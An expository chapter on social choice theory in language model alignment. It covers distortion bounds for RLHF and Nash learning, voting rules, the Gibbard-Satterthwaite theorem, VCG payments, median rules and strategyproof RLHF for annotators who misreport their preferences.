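Let *x* come from the policy that Nash learning finds and *y* from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore *L* times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's, and the ratio of the best policy's average utility to the Nash policy's is at most *L*/ℓ. This is the formula above, so Nash learning matches the lower bound exactly.

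For RLHF, the proof must use the inequality twice, because a Borda score measures success against a typical response and doesn't compare the winner directly with the best response. This gives an upper bound of (*L*/ℓ)². Another family of examples shows that RLHF's worst-case distortion is always higher than Nash learning's, and is at least about β when β is large. The table evaluates these formulas for training without a limit on drift.

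| β | Chance of picking the worst option over the best | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

None of these bounds grows with the number of responses *m*, whereas the classical bound grows as √*m*. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a 1 per cent chance of picking the worst option over the best is plausible. That corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. More random answers give better guarantees, but only with enough comparisons to distinguish small differences from noise.

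The same results apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models, ranked models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. If users have different tasks and tastes, another model could be about β times as useful on average as the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues were also concerned that the site showed new and highly ranked models more often, because the loss can be unlimited under some ways of choosing which models to pair.

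### When the assistant must stay close to the original model

The guarantee for Nash learning still holds when the policy's drift is limited. The best policy within the limit is one of the opponents that the Nash policy has to match, so the same proof applies. But RLHF can do far worse with this limit than without it.

Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. About one person in 2,200 values *b* at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. Response *a* is therefore about 220 times as useful as *b* on average. But *b* beats *c* in 5 comparisons out of 10,000, mostly because of the few people who value *b*, while *a* beats *c* in only 3.5. If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve *c*, the reward model gives *b* a higher reward than *a*.

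This would do no harm if the assistant could learn to produce *c*, which has the highest reward and the highest total. But if the original model almost never produces *c*, and the limit on drift keeps *c* rare, training moves the assistant from *a* to *b*. In examples of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited for any β.

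The example works only if *c* is common in the comparisons and rare in the model's own output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons and the output have the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer for RLHF with clipped rewards, where developers cap the size of the rewards. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

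Their bound depends on *B*, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the original model produces it. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order β*B*, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order β, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. So the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, and disagreement among users alone is not enough to cause it.

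This is the basis for calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF can even be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model" when the distributions match. The theorem is weaker than that, because a distortion of order β still allows a considerable loss. At β = 5, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.53 from single comparisons.

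Developers can influence which result applies to them. They come close to the favourable case if they collect comparisons between fresh samples from the model they are about to train, but may not if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers, particularly if that model often gave answers that theirs rarely gives. Both papers prove theorems about average utility and do not measure how satisfied users of a deployed model are.

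### Asking people for more

The lower bound for every rule assumes one comparison per person. A second comparison from the same person can reveal who cares strongly. If each person in the population of 20 and 80 compares the special response with two ordinary ones, and errors in the two answers are independent, the special response wins both comparisons 31 per cent of the time. An ordinary response compared with two other ordinary ones wins both only 25 per cent of the time. The special response wins both more often largely because the same devoted minority favours it each time.

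This evidence helps only if the rule uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds, even with several comparisons per person, for any rule that gives an option at most a 1/*m* chance when it loses to every other option by majority. These rules include the Borda count and maximal lotteries. A rule that respects majorities in this way can therefore fail to choose the response with the highest total utility, even when the data are enough to identify it.

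A second comparison from each person matters even more when the aim is something other than maximising total welfare. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish such cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in some models where utilities depend on known features of the responses. Developers could then maximise whatever measure of welfare they chose.

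Asking people to pick the best of three responses has a similar effect, because each answer gives two comparisons by the same person. Halpern and colleagues cite a result showing that these choices identify almost everything about preferences, again under conditions on how utilities vary across the population.

Developers can also record how long people take to answer. Choices between nearly equal options tend to take longer, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. But some people read slowly and others click without thinking. Assuming that two people who answer equally fast have equally strong preferences is an interpersonal comparison, much like assuming that everyone has the same β.

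Asking people directly how strongly they prefer one option to another can help a great deal when there are few options. Suppose the operators know the hundred rankings and ask each citizen whether she would prefer her middle response for certain or a coin toss between her best and her worst. With the utilities in the first table, everyone chooses the toss, so each citizen's middle response is worth less than 0.5 to her. The caution's total is then at most 60 and the full answer's at most 45, and the worst ratio for a refusal falls from 2.22 to 1.33.

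A second question replaces the coin toss with a one-in-four chance of the best response. The groups of 45 and 35 still choose the gamble, so the caution's total is below 40. The group of 20 now prefer their middle response, which puts the full answer's total between 40 and 45. The refusal must therefore have the highest total. Two yes-or-no questions remove all the distortion, provided that the operators accept a scale from 0 to 1 for everyone.

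## Why people misreport, and what payments do about it

Asking citizens how strongly they prefer one response to another helps only if they answer honestly. As the first section showed, some of the 20 can gain by exaggerating how much they like a full answer.

Suppose each of the three groups sends one delegate, who votes and reports utilities for all its members. Under plurality, the refusal wins if all the delegates vote honestly. If the delegate for the group of 20 votes for a full answer instead, the full answer wins 55 to 45, and each of the 20 gets 0.4 instead of 0. If the operators add up reported utilities, she can report 1 for the full answer instead of 0.4, which raises its total to 55, above the refusal's 45.

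Delegates can also gain by lying under rules that select the caution. With honest rankings, a maximal lottery always selects the caution, which gives each of the 35 a utility of only 0.2. If their delegate claims that they rank the caution last, majorities form the cycle described earlier, and the assistant answers in full 60 per cent of the time and cautions 10 per cent. This raises the expected utility of each of the 35 to 0.62. Under the Borda count, no delegate can gain by lying about the original three options. But once the operators add F′, the clumsier full answer, F beats the caution by 190 points to 185. The delegate of the 45 can then falsely rank F below F′, which cuts F to 145 points and makes the caution win.

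Researchers call such misreporting *manipulation*, which *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses as a technical term without implying blame. Boicheva (2012), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, explains that it can still do harm because people who vote strategically rely on guesses about how others will vote. If they guess wrong, the outcome may have little to do with what anyone wants. For example, if the delegate of the 35 ranked the caution last under the Borda count with three options, a refusal, the response her own group likes least, would win with 125 points. Honest voting would have avoided that result.

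Strategyproof rules spare people this guesswork. Lubin and Parkes (2012) add in *Approximate Strategyproofness* that these rules let organisers give everyone the same simple advice and let researchers treat the reports as evidence of what people want. The second benefit matters to developers who use people's reports as training data.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that voting rules can almost never be strategyproof. Their theorem covers any rule with these properties:

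- It accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- It picks a single option without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

Such a rule must have a dictator, who always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three or more, every rule without a dictator gives somebody a reason to lie in at least one profile of preferences. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

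Nisan derives the theorem from Arrow's in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Suppose a rule is strategyproof, and one person changes the winner from *x* to *y* by changing her ballot. Her old ballot must have ranked *x* above *y*, and her new one must rank *y* above *x*. Otherwise, she would gain by submitting one of the two ballots when the other was her true ranking.

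We can use the rule to build a social ranking. To compare R and C, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each person's order between them, and see which one wins. F can't win. Suppose we start from a profile where R wins and switch to the new ballots one at a time. For the winner to become F, somebody's new ballot would have to rank F above R or C, but every new ballot ranks F below both.

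The same reasoning shows that this social ranking meets Arrow's conditions:

- Independence: reordering the options below R and C can't change which of the two wins, because nobody has changed how she ranks R against C.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers R to C, R is at the top of every ballot and must win.
- Social ordering: if we move three options to the top, the winner still wins after we move either of the others back down. It therefore beats both of them in pairwise comparisons, which rules out a cycle.

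Arrow's theorem implies that the social ranking has a dictator, so the original rule always picks her favourite. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, proved both theorems side by side in almost identical steps. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, wrote the derivation of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem in formal logic and discussed gaps in the literature.

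Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't help a strategyproof rule that avoids chance. Once everyone else has reported, a person's report can only select from a fixed menu of outcomes. For the rule to be strategyproof, she must get her favourite outcome on that menu, however strongly she prefers it.

### Drawing a ballot at random

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the theorem to rules that turn rankings into probabilities. Gibbard called such a rule strategyproof if no misreport could raise a person's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with her ranking. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single person's ballot or can choose only between two fixed options.

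For example, the operators could draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategyproof, but they might draw two responses that everyone considers worse than a third. If there are at least three responses and a rule must never pick one when everyone prefers another, the only strategyproof rule is *random dictatorship*. The operators draw one person's ballot, with each person's chance fixed in advance, and choose its top response.

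Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a person's ballot matters only if the operators draw it, and then it alone decides the outcome, so putting anything but her favourite first can only hurt her. If each of the hundred citizens' ballots is equally likely to be drawn, the assistant refuses 45 per cent of the time, answers in full 35 per cent and cautions 20 per cent. On the first table's scales, the expected total is 42.5, compared with 45 for always refusing.

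However, everyone may prefer some other outcome to the draw. Suppose the 45 and the 35 valued a caution at 0.6 instead of 0.2. The draw would give them expected utilities of 0.57 and 0.47, and the 20 would expect 0.34, so all hundred citizens would prefer a certain caution. But the draw's probabilities would stay the same, because the citizens' rankings haven't changed. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule for three or more options can always avoid this problem only if it has an ordinary dictator. He considered all these rules unattractive for making a community's decisions. Random draws may be easier to accept for an assistant that answers thousands of similar requests than for a single election, because each group would get its favourite response in a share of conversations roughly proportional to its size.

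### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* implies that a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of bargaining, can't avoid these limits if each person has a *dominant strategy*. A dominant strategy serves a person at least as well as any other strategy, whatever other people do.

Suppose the operators have designed such a procedure for the three delegates. They could get the same outcome from a program that asks each delegate for her group's preferences and plays her dominant strategy for her. If she lied, the program would play a strategy suited to different preferences, which can't serve her better than her dominant one. The program is therefore strategyproof, so any limit on strategyproof rules also applies to the original procedure.

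This form of the principle doesn't cover plurality voting, because the delegate of the 20 has no dominant strategy. She should vote for a full answer if that would defeat a refusal, but for a caution if the other delegates' votes would let the caution win. The principle also ignores the effort of stating preferences. Nisan notes that procedures with several rounds can greatly reduce communication, which matters when nobody could rank all the responses a language model might give.

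### Paying for one's effect on others

With payments, each outcome on a person's menu can have a price. She then chooses a more expensive outcome only if it is worth the extra money to her, so the strength of her preference affects the result.

An auction of a single item shows how to set the price. If the seller gives the item free to whoever claims to value it most, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. In the *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey proposed, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $500 to you and the highest other bid is $300. Any bid above $300 wins the item for $300, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the highest other bid is $600, you could win only by paying more than the item is worth to you. So you can't do better than to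 bid $500.

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism* (VCG) extends this idea to any group decision:

1. Each person reports how much money each option is worth to her.
2. The mechanism chooses the option with the highest total.
3. For each person, it works out the highest total the others could have had without her.
4. It subtracts the total the others get from the chosen option, and she pays the difference.

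Each person thus pays for the loss that her presence imposes on the others. To apply this to the public assistant, suppose each point of utility in the first table is worth $1,000 to a citizen. The delegates' honest reports are then:

| Delegate | Refuse (R) | Caution (C) | Full answer (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 45 | $45,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Of the 35 | $0 | $7,000 | $35,000 |
| Of the 20 | $0 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
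| Total | $45,000 | $36,000 | $43,000 |

The mechanism chooses a refusal. Without the delegate for the 45, it would have chosen a full answer, worth $43,000 to the other two groups, who get nothing from a refusal. She therefore pays $43,000, which leaves her group $2,000 better off. The other two delegates pay nothing, because a refusal would have won without either of them.

Now suppose the delegate of the 20 exaggerates again and reports $20,000 for a full answer. The full answer wins with $55,000. Without her, the others would have had a refusal worth $45,000 to them, but they now get a full answer worth $35,000. She pays the $10,000 difference for a response worth $8,000 to her group, so the lie costs the group $2,000.

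Honesty is always best under VCG because of how the payments combine with people's values. If the mechanism chooses option *a*, person *i*'s value minus her payment is

*v*ᵢ(*a*) + (the others' total for *a*) − (the highest total the others could have had without her).

Her report can't affect the last term. The first two add up to the total value of *a* to everyone, taking the others' reports at face value, and the mechanism maximises this total if she tells the truth.

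This argument assumes that a person's utility is *quasilinear*, meaning that it equals her value for the chosen option minus her payment. Every dollar must matter equally to her, however much she pays and whichever option wins. A delegate who has only $20,000 doesn't fit this assumption, since she can't pay $43,000. If the operators limited reports to what people could afford, the total for a refusal would fall to $20,000, and a full answer would win.

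VCG also doesn't stop groups from lying together. Suppose the hundred citizens report separately, and each of the 20 claims that a full answer is worth $1,000 to her when it is really worth $400. The full answer then wins by $55,000 to $45,000. Removing any one person wouldn't change the result, so nobody pays anything, and each of the 20 gains $400. Boicheva describes a stricter requirement, *group strategyproofness*, under which no group can gain in this way.

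### Dollars as a common scale

Nisan calls money a "yardstick" for how much more a person likes one option than another. VCG also uses money to make interpersonal comparisons. When the mechanism adds one delegate's $35,000 for a full answer to another's $8,000, it treats a dollar as worth the same to both. The resulting sum measures willingness to pay, though economists often call it social welfare.

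Suppose a rich bidder would pay up to $500 for an item, and a poor bidder would pay up to $300. In a second-price auction, the rich bidder gets the item for $300. If an extra dollar does the poor bidder twice as much good as it does the rich one, the item is worth 600 to her and 500 to the rich bidder, measured in the rich bidder's dollars, so the auction gives it to the person who benefits less. This happens whenever an extra dollar does the poor bidder more than five thirds as much good as it does the rich one.

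If the poor bidder, rather than the seller, received the $300, she would be as well off as if she had won the item for free, and the rich bidder would be $200 better off. But if she expected the payment, she would have a reason to bid more than $300 to drive it up. Sellers usually keep the money, so the losing bidder is not compensated.

Someone who rejects interpersonal comparisons can still defend the auction on the narrower ground that, once it ends, no resale of the item could benefit both bidders. The poor bidder won't pay the $500 the rich one would want for it. However, giving the item to the poor bidder and letting her sell it would also pass this test. Choosing between the two arrangements requires a view about who should have the money.

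Nor does strategyproofness require treating dollars equally. Nisan presents a theorem by Kevin Roberts about mechanisms with payments, for cases where at least three options can win and people may have any values. Every strategyproof mechanism chooses the option with the highest value of

*c*(*a*) + *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*),

where the *w*s are weights on people and *c*(*a*) is a bonus or penalty for option *a*. The designer fixes both in advance. Honesty therefore leaves the weights as open as they were in Harsanyi's theorem.

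An auctioneer could, for example, count each of the poor bidder's dollars twice. Her $300 bid would then count as $600 and beat the rich bidder's $500. She would pay $250, the lowest bid that would have matched the rich bidder's. Both would still have a reason to bid honestly. But the auctioneer would have to justify the weight of 2 and find a way to tell who was poor, since anybody could gain by pretending to be.

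### Auctions for influence over language models

Developers typically pay annotators for their judgements in training, but under VCG an annotator whose report changed the outcome would owe money. Such payments therefore suit companies with commercial interests in a model's output better than they suit ordinary annotators.

In 2024, Paul Dütting and colleagues proposed an auction for writing advertisements jointly. Each advertiser has its own language model and bids for influence over the text, which the system produces one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Payments follow a second-price rule. This kind of auction is easier to defend for advertisements than for a public assistant, where it would give wealthy citizens more control over what everyone else reads.

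Other researchers train neural networks to act as auctions. During training, they penalise the network for *regret*, which is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. They estimate regret by searching for the most profitable lie. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, this search can miss it, so an auction may look strategyproof when it isn't. Some designs avoid the search by using a network structure that ensures bidders can't gain by misreporting, but this restricts the auctions that the network can represent.

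### When payments are unavailable

Laws and moral objections rule out many payments. Boicheva gives the example of organs for transplant, which are illegal to buy and sell. She also notes that people may find it hard to put a value on each option, and that organisers may be unable to collect or enforce payments. An assistant with anonymous users around the world would face this last problem. Even where payment is possible, people with little money may object to a system in which influence costs money.

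The payments may also fail to cover the cost of a project. Suppose a bridge costs $100,000 and is worth $40,000 to each of three towns. The total value is $120,000, so the bridge is worth building. Under VCG, each town pays the cost minus the value to the other two, which is $20,000. That raises $60,000 and leaves $40,000 unpaid. Nisan shows that a strategyproof mechanism can't recover the full cost if it always builds the bridge when the bridge is worth the cost and never leaves a town worse off.

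Trade can create a similar shortfall. If a seller values an item at $40 and a buyer values it at $60, VCG charges the buyer $40 and pays the seller $60, so someone else must supply the missing $20. In other cases VCG leaves a surplus, such as the $43,000 paid by the delegate of the group of 45. If the operators shared that money between the groups of 35 and 20, both groups would have a reason to inflate their reports to raise that payment.

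Without payments, people's reports can be almost useless for finding out who values something most. In *Mechanism Design w/o Money*, Shah considers a single item that *n* people want. No strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/*n* of the highest possible total value, and a lottery with equal chances guarantees that much.

Without payments, a claimant who cares only about getting the item will send whichever report gives her the best chance of getting it, whatever it is worth to her. A strategyproof rule must therefore give her the same chance whatever value she reports. Suppose a hundred claimants each value the item at $1. At least one of them has a chance of 1 per cent or less. If the item's value to her rises to $1 million, her chance stays the same, so the rule achieves an expected total value of at most about $10,000 out of a possible $1 million. A second-price auction would give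 her the item and achieve the full $1 million.

*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) proves a similar result for group decisions with *m* possible outcomes. If there are enough people and no limit on their values, no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee more than 1/*m* of the best total. Choosing an outcome at random, without asking anyone, guarantees the same share. Strategyproof rules can do much better when people's preferences follow a known pattern, as with the three evaluators whose median rating became the score. Credits that people can spend only inside the mechanism can also partly replace money.

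How much a lottery loses depends on how we compare people's utilities. Between the rich and the poor bidder, the lottery's winner is willing to pay $400 on average, compared with $500 for the auction's winner. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to the poor bidder, the lottery averages $550 in the rich bidder's dollars, while the auction still yields $500. If we scale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the item is worth 1 to every claimant, so the lottery loses nothing.

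## Truthful group decisions without payments

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but the hundred citizens all place them on a line from refusal through caution to full answer, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. With preferences like these, the operators can reach a compromise without giving anyone a reason to lie.

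### The median on a line

Suppose the options lie on a line, as R, C and F do. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if she has a favourite point on the line, her peak, and always prefers the option closer to her peak when two options are on the same side of it. The definition doesn't restrict how she compares options on opposite sides, so someone whose peak is C may rank R and F either way.

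Under the median rule, each person names her peak and the assistant picks the middle one. Of the 100 citizens, 45 name R, 20 name C and 35 name F. Counting along the line from R to F, the 50th and 51st citizens both name C, so the assistant cautions.

No citizen can gain by lying about her peak. Suppose her peak is left of the median. Naming another point left of the median changes nothing, and naming a point to its right either changes nothing or moves the median right, away from her peak. The same argument applies in reverse to a citizen whose peak is right of the median, and a citizen whose peak is the median already has her favourite. Groups can't gain by lying either. To move the median right, at least one member whose peak is at or left of the median must name a point to its right, and the move makes her worse off.

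The proof fails if preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose the 35 again come to dislike lectures more than refusals and rank the options F, R, C. The median of the peaks is still C, which is now their last choice. If their delegate names R instead of F, refusal gets 80 votes and wins, which her group prefers to C.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of such rules. Suppose a rule asks only for peaks, is strategyproof, treats people alike and never picks an option when everyone prefers another. With *n* people, it must pick the median of their *n* peaks and *n* − 1 fixed votes, which the designer places on the line in advance. Any placement works, because the fixed votes don't depend on what people report.

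With 100 citizens, there are 99 fixed votes, and the outcome is the 100th of the 199 votes, counting from R. If 49 fixed votes are at R and 50 at F, the assistant cautions as before. If 66 are at R and 33 at F, it refuses, because the 45 citizens' votes at R bring the total there to 111. Under this second placement, the assistant moves beyond a refusal only if at least 67 citizens want it to, and it answers in full only if at least 67 name F. If the rule may ignore unanimous wishes, the designer gets two more fixed votes, and placing all 101 at R makes the assistant refuse however the citizens vote.

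### More than one setting

The operators could take a separate median for each of an assistant's many settings. This stays truthful if every combination of settings is possible and nobody's preference about one setting depends on how another is set.

Suppose three citizens vote on whether the assistant should give details about climbing, and separately on whether it should add warnings. Carol wants both, and thinks details without warnings would be the worst combination. The second citizen wants details without warnings, and the third wants neither. If Carol votes honestly, details win two to one and warnings lose two to one, which is the result she likes least. If she votes against details, the assistant provides neither, which she prefers.

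Even honest votes can lead to a result that everyone would want to change. Suppose there are three settings, each from 0 to 1, and each of three citizens wants a different one at 1 and the other two at 0. The median vote on every setting is 0. If people prefer points closer to their ideal, all three would rather have each setting at one third, because each would then be 0.82 away from her ideal instead of 1.

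### What truthfulness costs on a line

*Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) asks how much a planner must give up to get honest reports without payments. In its basic problem, people live along a street and the planner chooses where to put a public facility, such as a library. Each person's disutility is her distance from it.

If the planner wants the smallest total distance, placing the library at the median achieves it while giving people no reason to lie. Moving the library a short way from the median takes it farther from at least half the people and nearer to at most half, so the total can't fall.

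This result doesn't make the caution a good choice for the hundred citizens, because their utilities can't be distances along one line. The 45 lose four times as much utility going from R to C as from C to F, so C would have to lie much closer to F, but for the 35 it would have to lie much closer to R.

A planner may instead want to minimise the largest distance anyone has to travel. The best site is then halfway between the two outermost people, but either of them can pull it closer by lying about where they live. If they live at 0 and 10, the library goes to 5. If the person at 10 claims to live at 20, the library moves to 10, where she actually lives.

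A truthful alternative is to build the library next to the leftmost home. The largest distance is then the whole length of the inhabited stretch of street instead of half of it, a ratio of 2. The median's ratio is also at most 2, because the median always lies within that stretch.

No truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 without using chance. If one could, then with people at 0 and 10 it would have to build strictly between them, say at 6, because building at either end or beyond gives a ratio of at least 2. Now suppose the second person really lives at 6. If she reports this honestly, the rule must build strictly between 0 and 6, by the same reasoning. But she can get the library at 6 by claiming to live at 10, so the rule is not truthful. The same argument works for any site between 0 and 10.

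Randomizing the choice of site lowers the ratio to 3/2. The planner builds at the leftmost home with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. If the rightmost person claims to live *d* farther out, the midpoint moves *d*/2 towards her, which shortens her expected distance by *d*/4. But the right-hand site moves *d* away from her home, which lengthens it by *d*/4, so she gains nothing. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no truthful rule, even a randomized one, has a ratio below 3/2.

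With two libraries, where everyone uses the nearer one, even a rule that minimizes total distance can be manipulated. Suppose four people live at 0, 3, 3 and 5. The best sites are 0 and 3, which leaves the person at 5 a distance of 2 from the nearer library. If she claims to live at 6.5, the best sites become 3 and 6.5, and she is only 1.5 away. The operators of the public assistant would face the same problem if they ran two versions and let each citizen choose. A second version would leave fewer people dissatisfied but give some citizens a new reason to exaggerate.

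### Random dictatorship and its worst case

Random dictatorship gives the hundred citizens an expected total of 42.5 out of a possible 45, against 36 for the median rule. It also gives every group something, with an expected 0.49 for each of the 45, 0.39 for each of the 35 and 0.34 for each of the 20.

Random dictatorship does badly when people have different favourites but share a good second choice. Suppose each of a hundred people has her own favourite, worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and everyone values one compromise at 0.99. The compromise gives a total utility of 99, but random dictatorship gives only 1. The ratio of the best possible total to the expected total under random dictatorship grows without limit as the number of people increases. For *n* people it can't exceed *n* if utilities are never negative, because each person has at least a 1/*n* chance of getting her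 favourite.

If welfare means improvement over a baseline, random dictatorship can fail to achieve any of the possible gain, even with only two people. Suppose Alice wants "yes" on two questions, by margins of 1.1 and 0.9, and Bob wants "no" on both, by margins of 0.9 and 1.1. Answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second makes each of them 0.1 better off than tossing a coin for each question. Random dictatorship answers "yes" to both or "no" to both with equal chances, which is worth as much to each of them as the coin tosses.

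### Annotators who misreport

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who lie to influence the trained model. Each of *k* annotators compares *n* fixed pairs of responses. Her reward from a response is a weighted sum of its features, and she chooses between responses with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. A dishonest annotator invents different weights and answers as if they were her own. She wants the trained model to give her a high reward, while the developers want the highest average reward across annotators.

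In one of their examples, which we can describe in terms of detail and warnings, the model can give two responses:

| Response | Detail | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |

Alice cares only about detail and Bob only about warnings. Response A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If Alice answers as though she disliked warnings as much as she likes detail, her apparent reward from A falls from 0.5 to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B, and Alice's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which favours the worst-off annotator, if Bob instead gives each feature a weight of one half.

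A single liar can also reduce average reward almost to zero. Suppose everyone else likes response A, and the liar slightly prefers B, which has a large amount of some feature that nobody cares about. She claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, and B wins. In this example, the other annotators' preferences are so mild that together they barely match one extreme report. With three or more annotators, developers could prevent this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but Alice's lie would still work.

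Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with *k* annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best average reward. With a hundred annotators, the guarantee is at most 1 per cent. The proof gives each response its own feature, so that annotators can rank the responses in any order and the training method becomes a voting rule. If the rule is deterministic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it either always picks one annotator's favourite, making her a dictator, or only ever chooses between two fixed responses. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to everyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to each of the others. The method then achieves a total reward of 1 when nearly *k* was possible. If the rule is randomised, the same bound follows from a case in which each annotator has a different favourite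 but all share a second choice.

To do better, they restrict the problem and adapt the median rule. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, choosing those that make her answers most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, it takes the median of the annotators' weights, and it repeats this for all the weights within the margins of error.
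4. It picks the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantee holds only if the average feature values that policies can produce form a box, meaning that the developers can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If the method had people's exact reported weights, only the sign of each median weight would matter. An annotator who likes warnings could change the sign of the median weight on warnings only from positive to negative, which would hurt her.

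A refusal, a caution and a full answer leave such a box incomplete. If the two features are detail and warnings, a refusal has neither, a caution has only warnings and a full answer has only detail. The method would also need the fourth corner, a full answer with warnings.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because it estimates the weights. An annotator with a weak preference may exaggerate it so that random error doesn't reverse its sign. With *d* features and *n* comparisons, her gain is at most of order √(*d*/*n*), multiplied by a factor that is larger when her comparisons provide little information about some of the possible policies. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the limit on her gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee for average reward.

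That guarantee has two terms. The first is of order √(*d*/*k*) and shrinks as more annotators take part. The second is of order *k*√(*d*/*n*), so if the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant.

The first term relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of annotators grows, which doesn't happen in lopsided populations. If 60 per cent of annotators give warnings a weight of 1 and the other 40 per cent give them −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many annotators there are. The method would add warnings even though they lower the average reward. The March 2025 version of the paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much real annotators could gain by lying or how much reward would be lost by using the median.

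### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. For each query, the deployed model chooses randomly between two candidate responses, with Bradley-Terry probabilities that depend on its own weights. A person's welfare is her average gain in utility compared with tossing a coin for every query.

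A model can be summarised by its *impact*, a list with one number for each feature. For each query, the difference in features between the two responses is multiplied by the model's probability of choosing the first response minus one half. The impact is the average of these products over all queries.

Suppose a model chooses whether to add one unit of detail in half of all queries, and one unit of warnings in the other half. If it adds detail 80 per cent of the time and warnings 40 per cent of the time, its impact is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on detail and 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 on warnings. Someone who weights detail at 2 and warnings at 1 gets a welfare of 2 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.25.

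Welfare is thus a weighted sum of the impact's entries. With a finite number of queries, the achievable impacts form a polytope (a solid with flat faces), much like the polytope of policies in Alamdari and colleagues' voting by volume. Maximising total welfare means finding the point of this polytope that lies farthest in the direction of people's average weights.

This structure makes a separate vote on each query truthful. The mechanism uses a person's reported weights to determine which response she prefers for each query, ignoring how strongly she prefers it. It can then use any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it. Welfare adds up over queries, so nobody's best vote on one query depends on the result of another, as Carol's did. Each query also has only two responses, and majority voting between two responses is strategyproof.

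Random dictatorship belongs to this family, since it chooses each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Developers could implement it by training a model for each person and drawing one at random, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare, exactly or as closely as the developers like. They also prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare, as it did with Alice and Bob.

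### Four datasets and a floor on harm

To see how large the loss might be in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of human choices, then compared random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare. The majority margin in the table is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, averaged over queries, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20.

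| Dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment (language model responses) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue (food donations) | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, but it stays far from the worst case. The Food Rescue dataset has 19 participants, and the Community Alignment dataset has 2,387 annotators after the researchers removed those with fewer than 20 comparisons.

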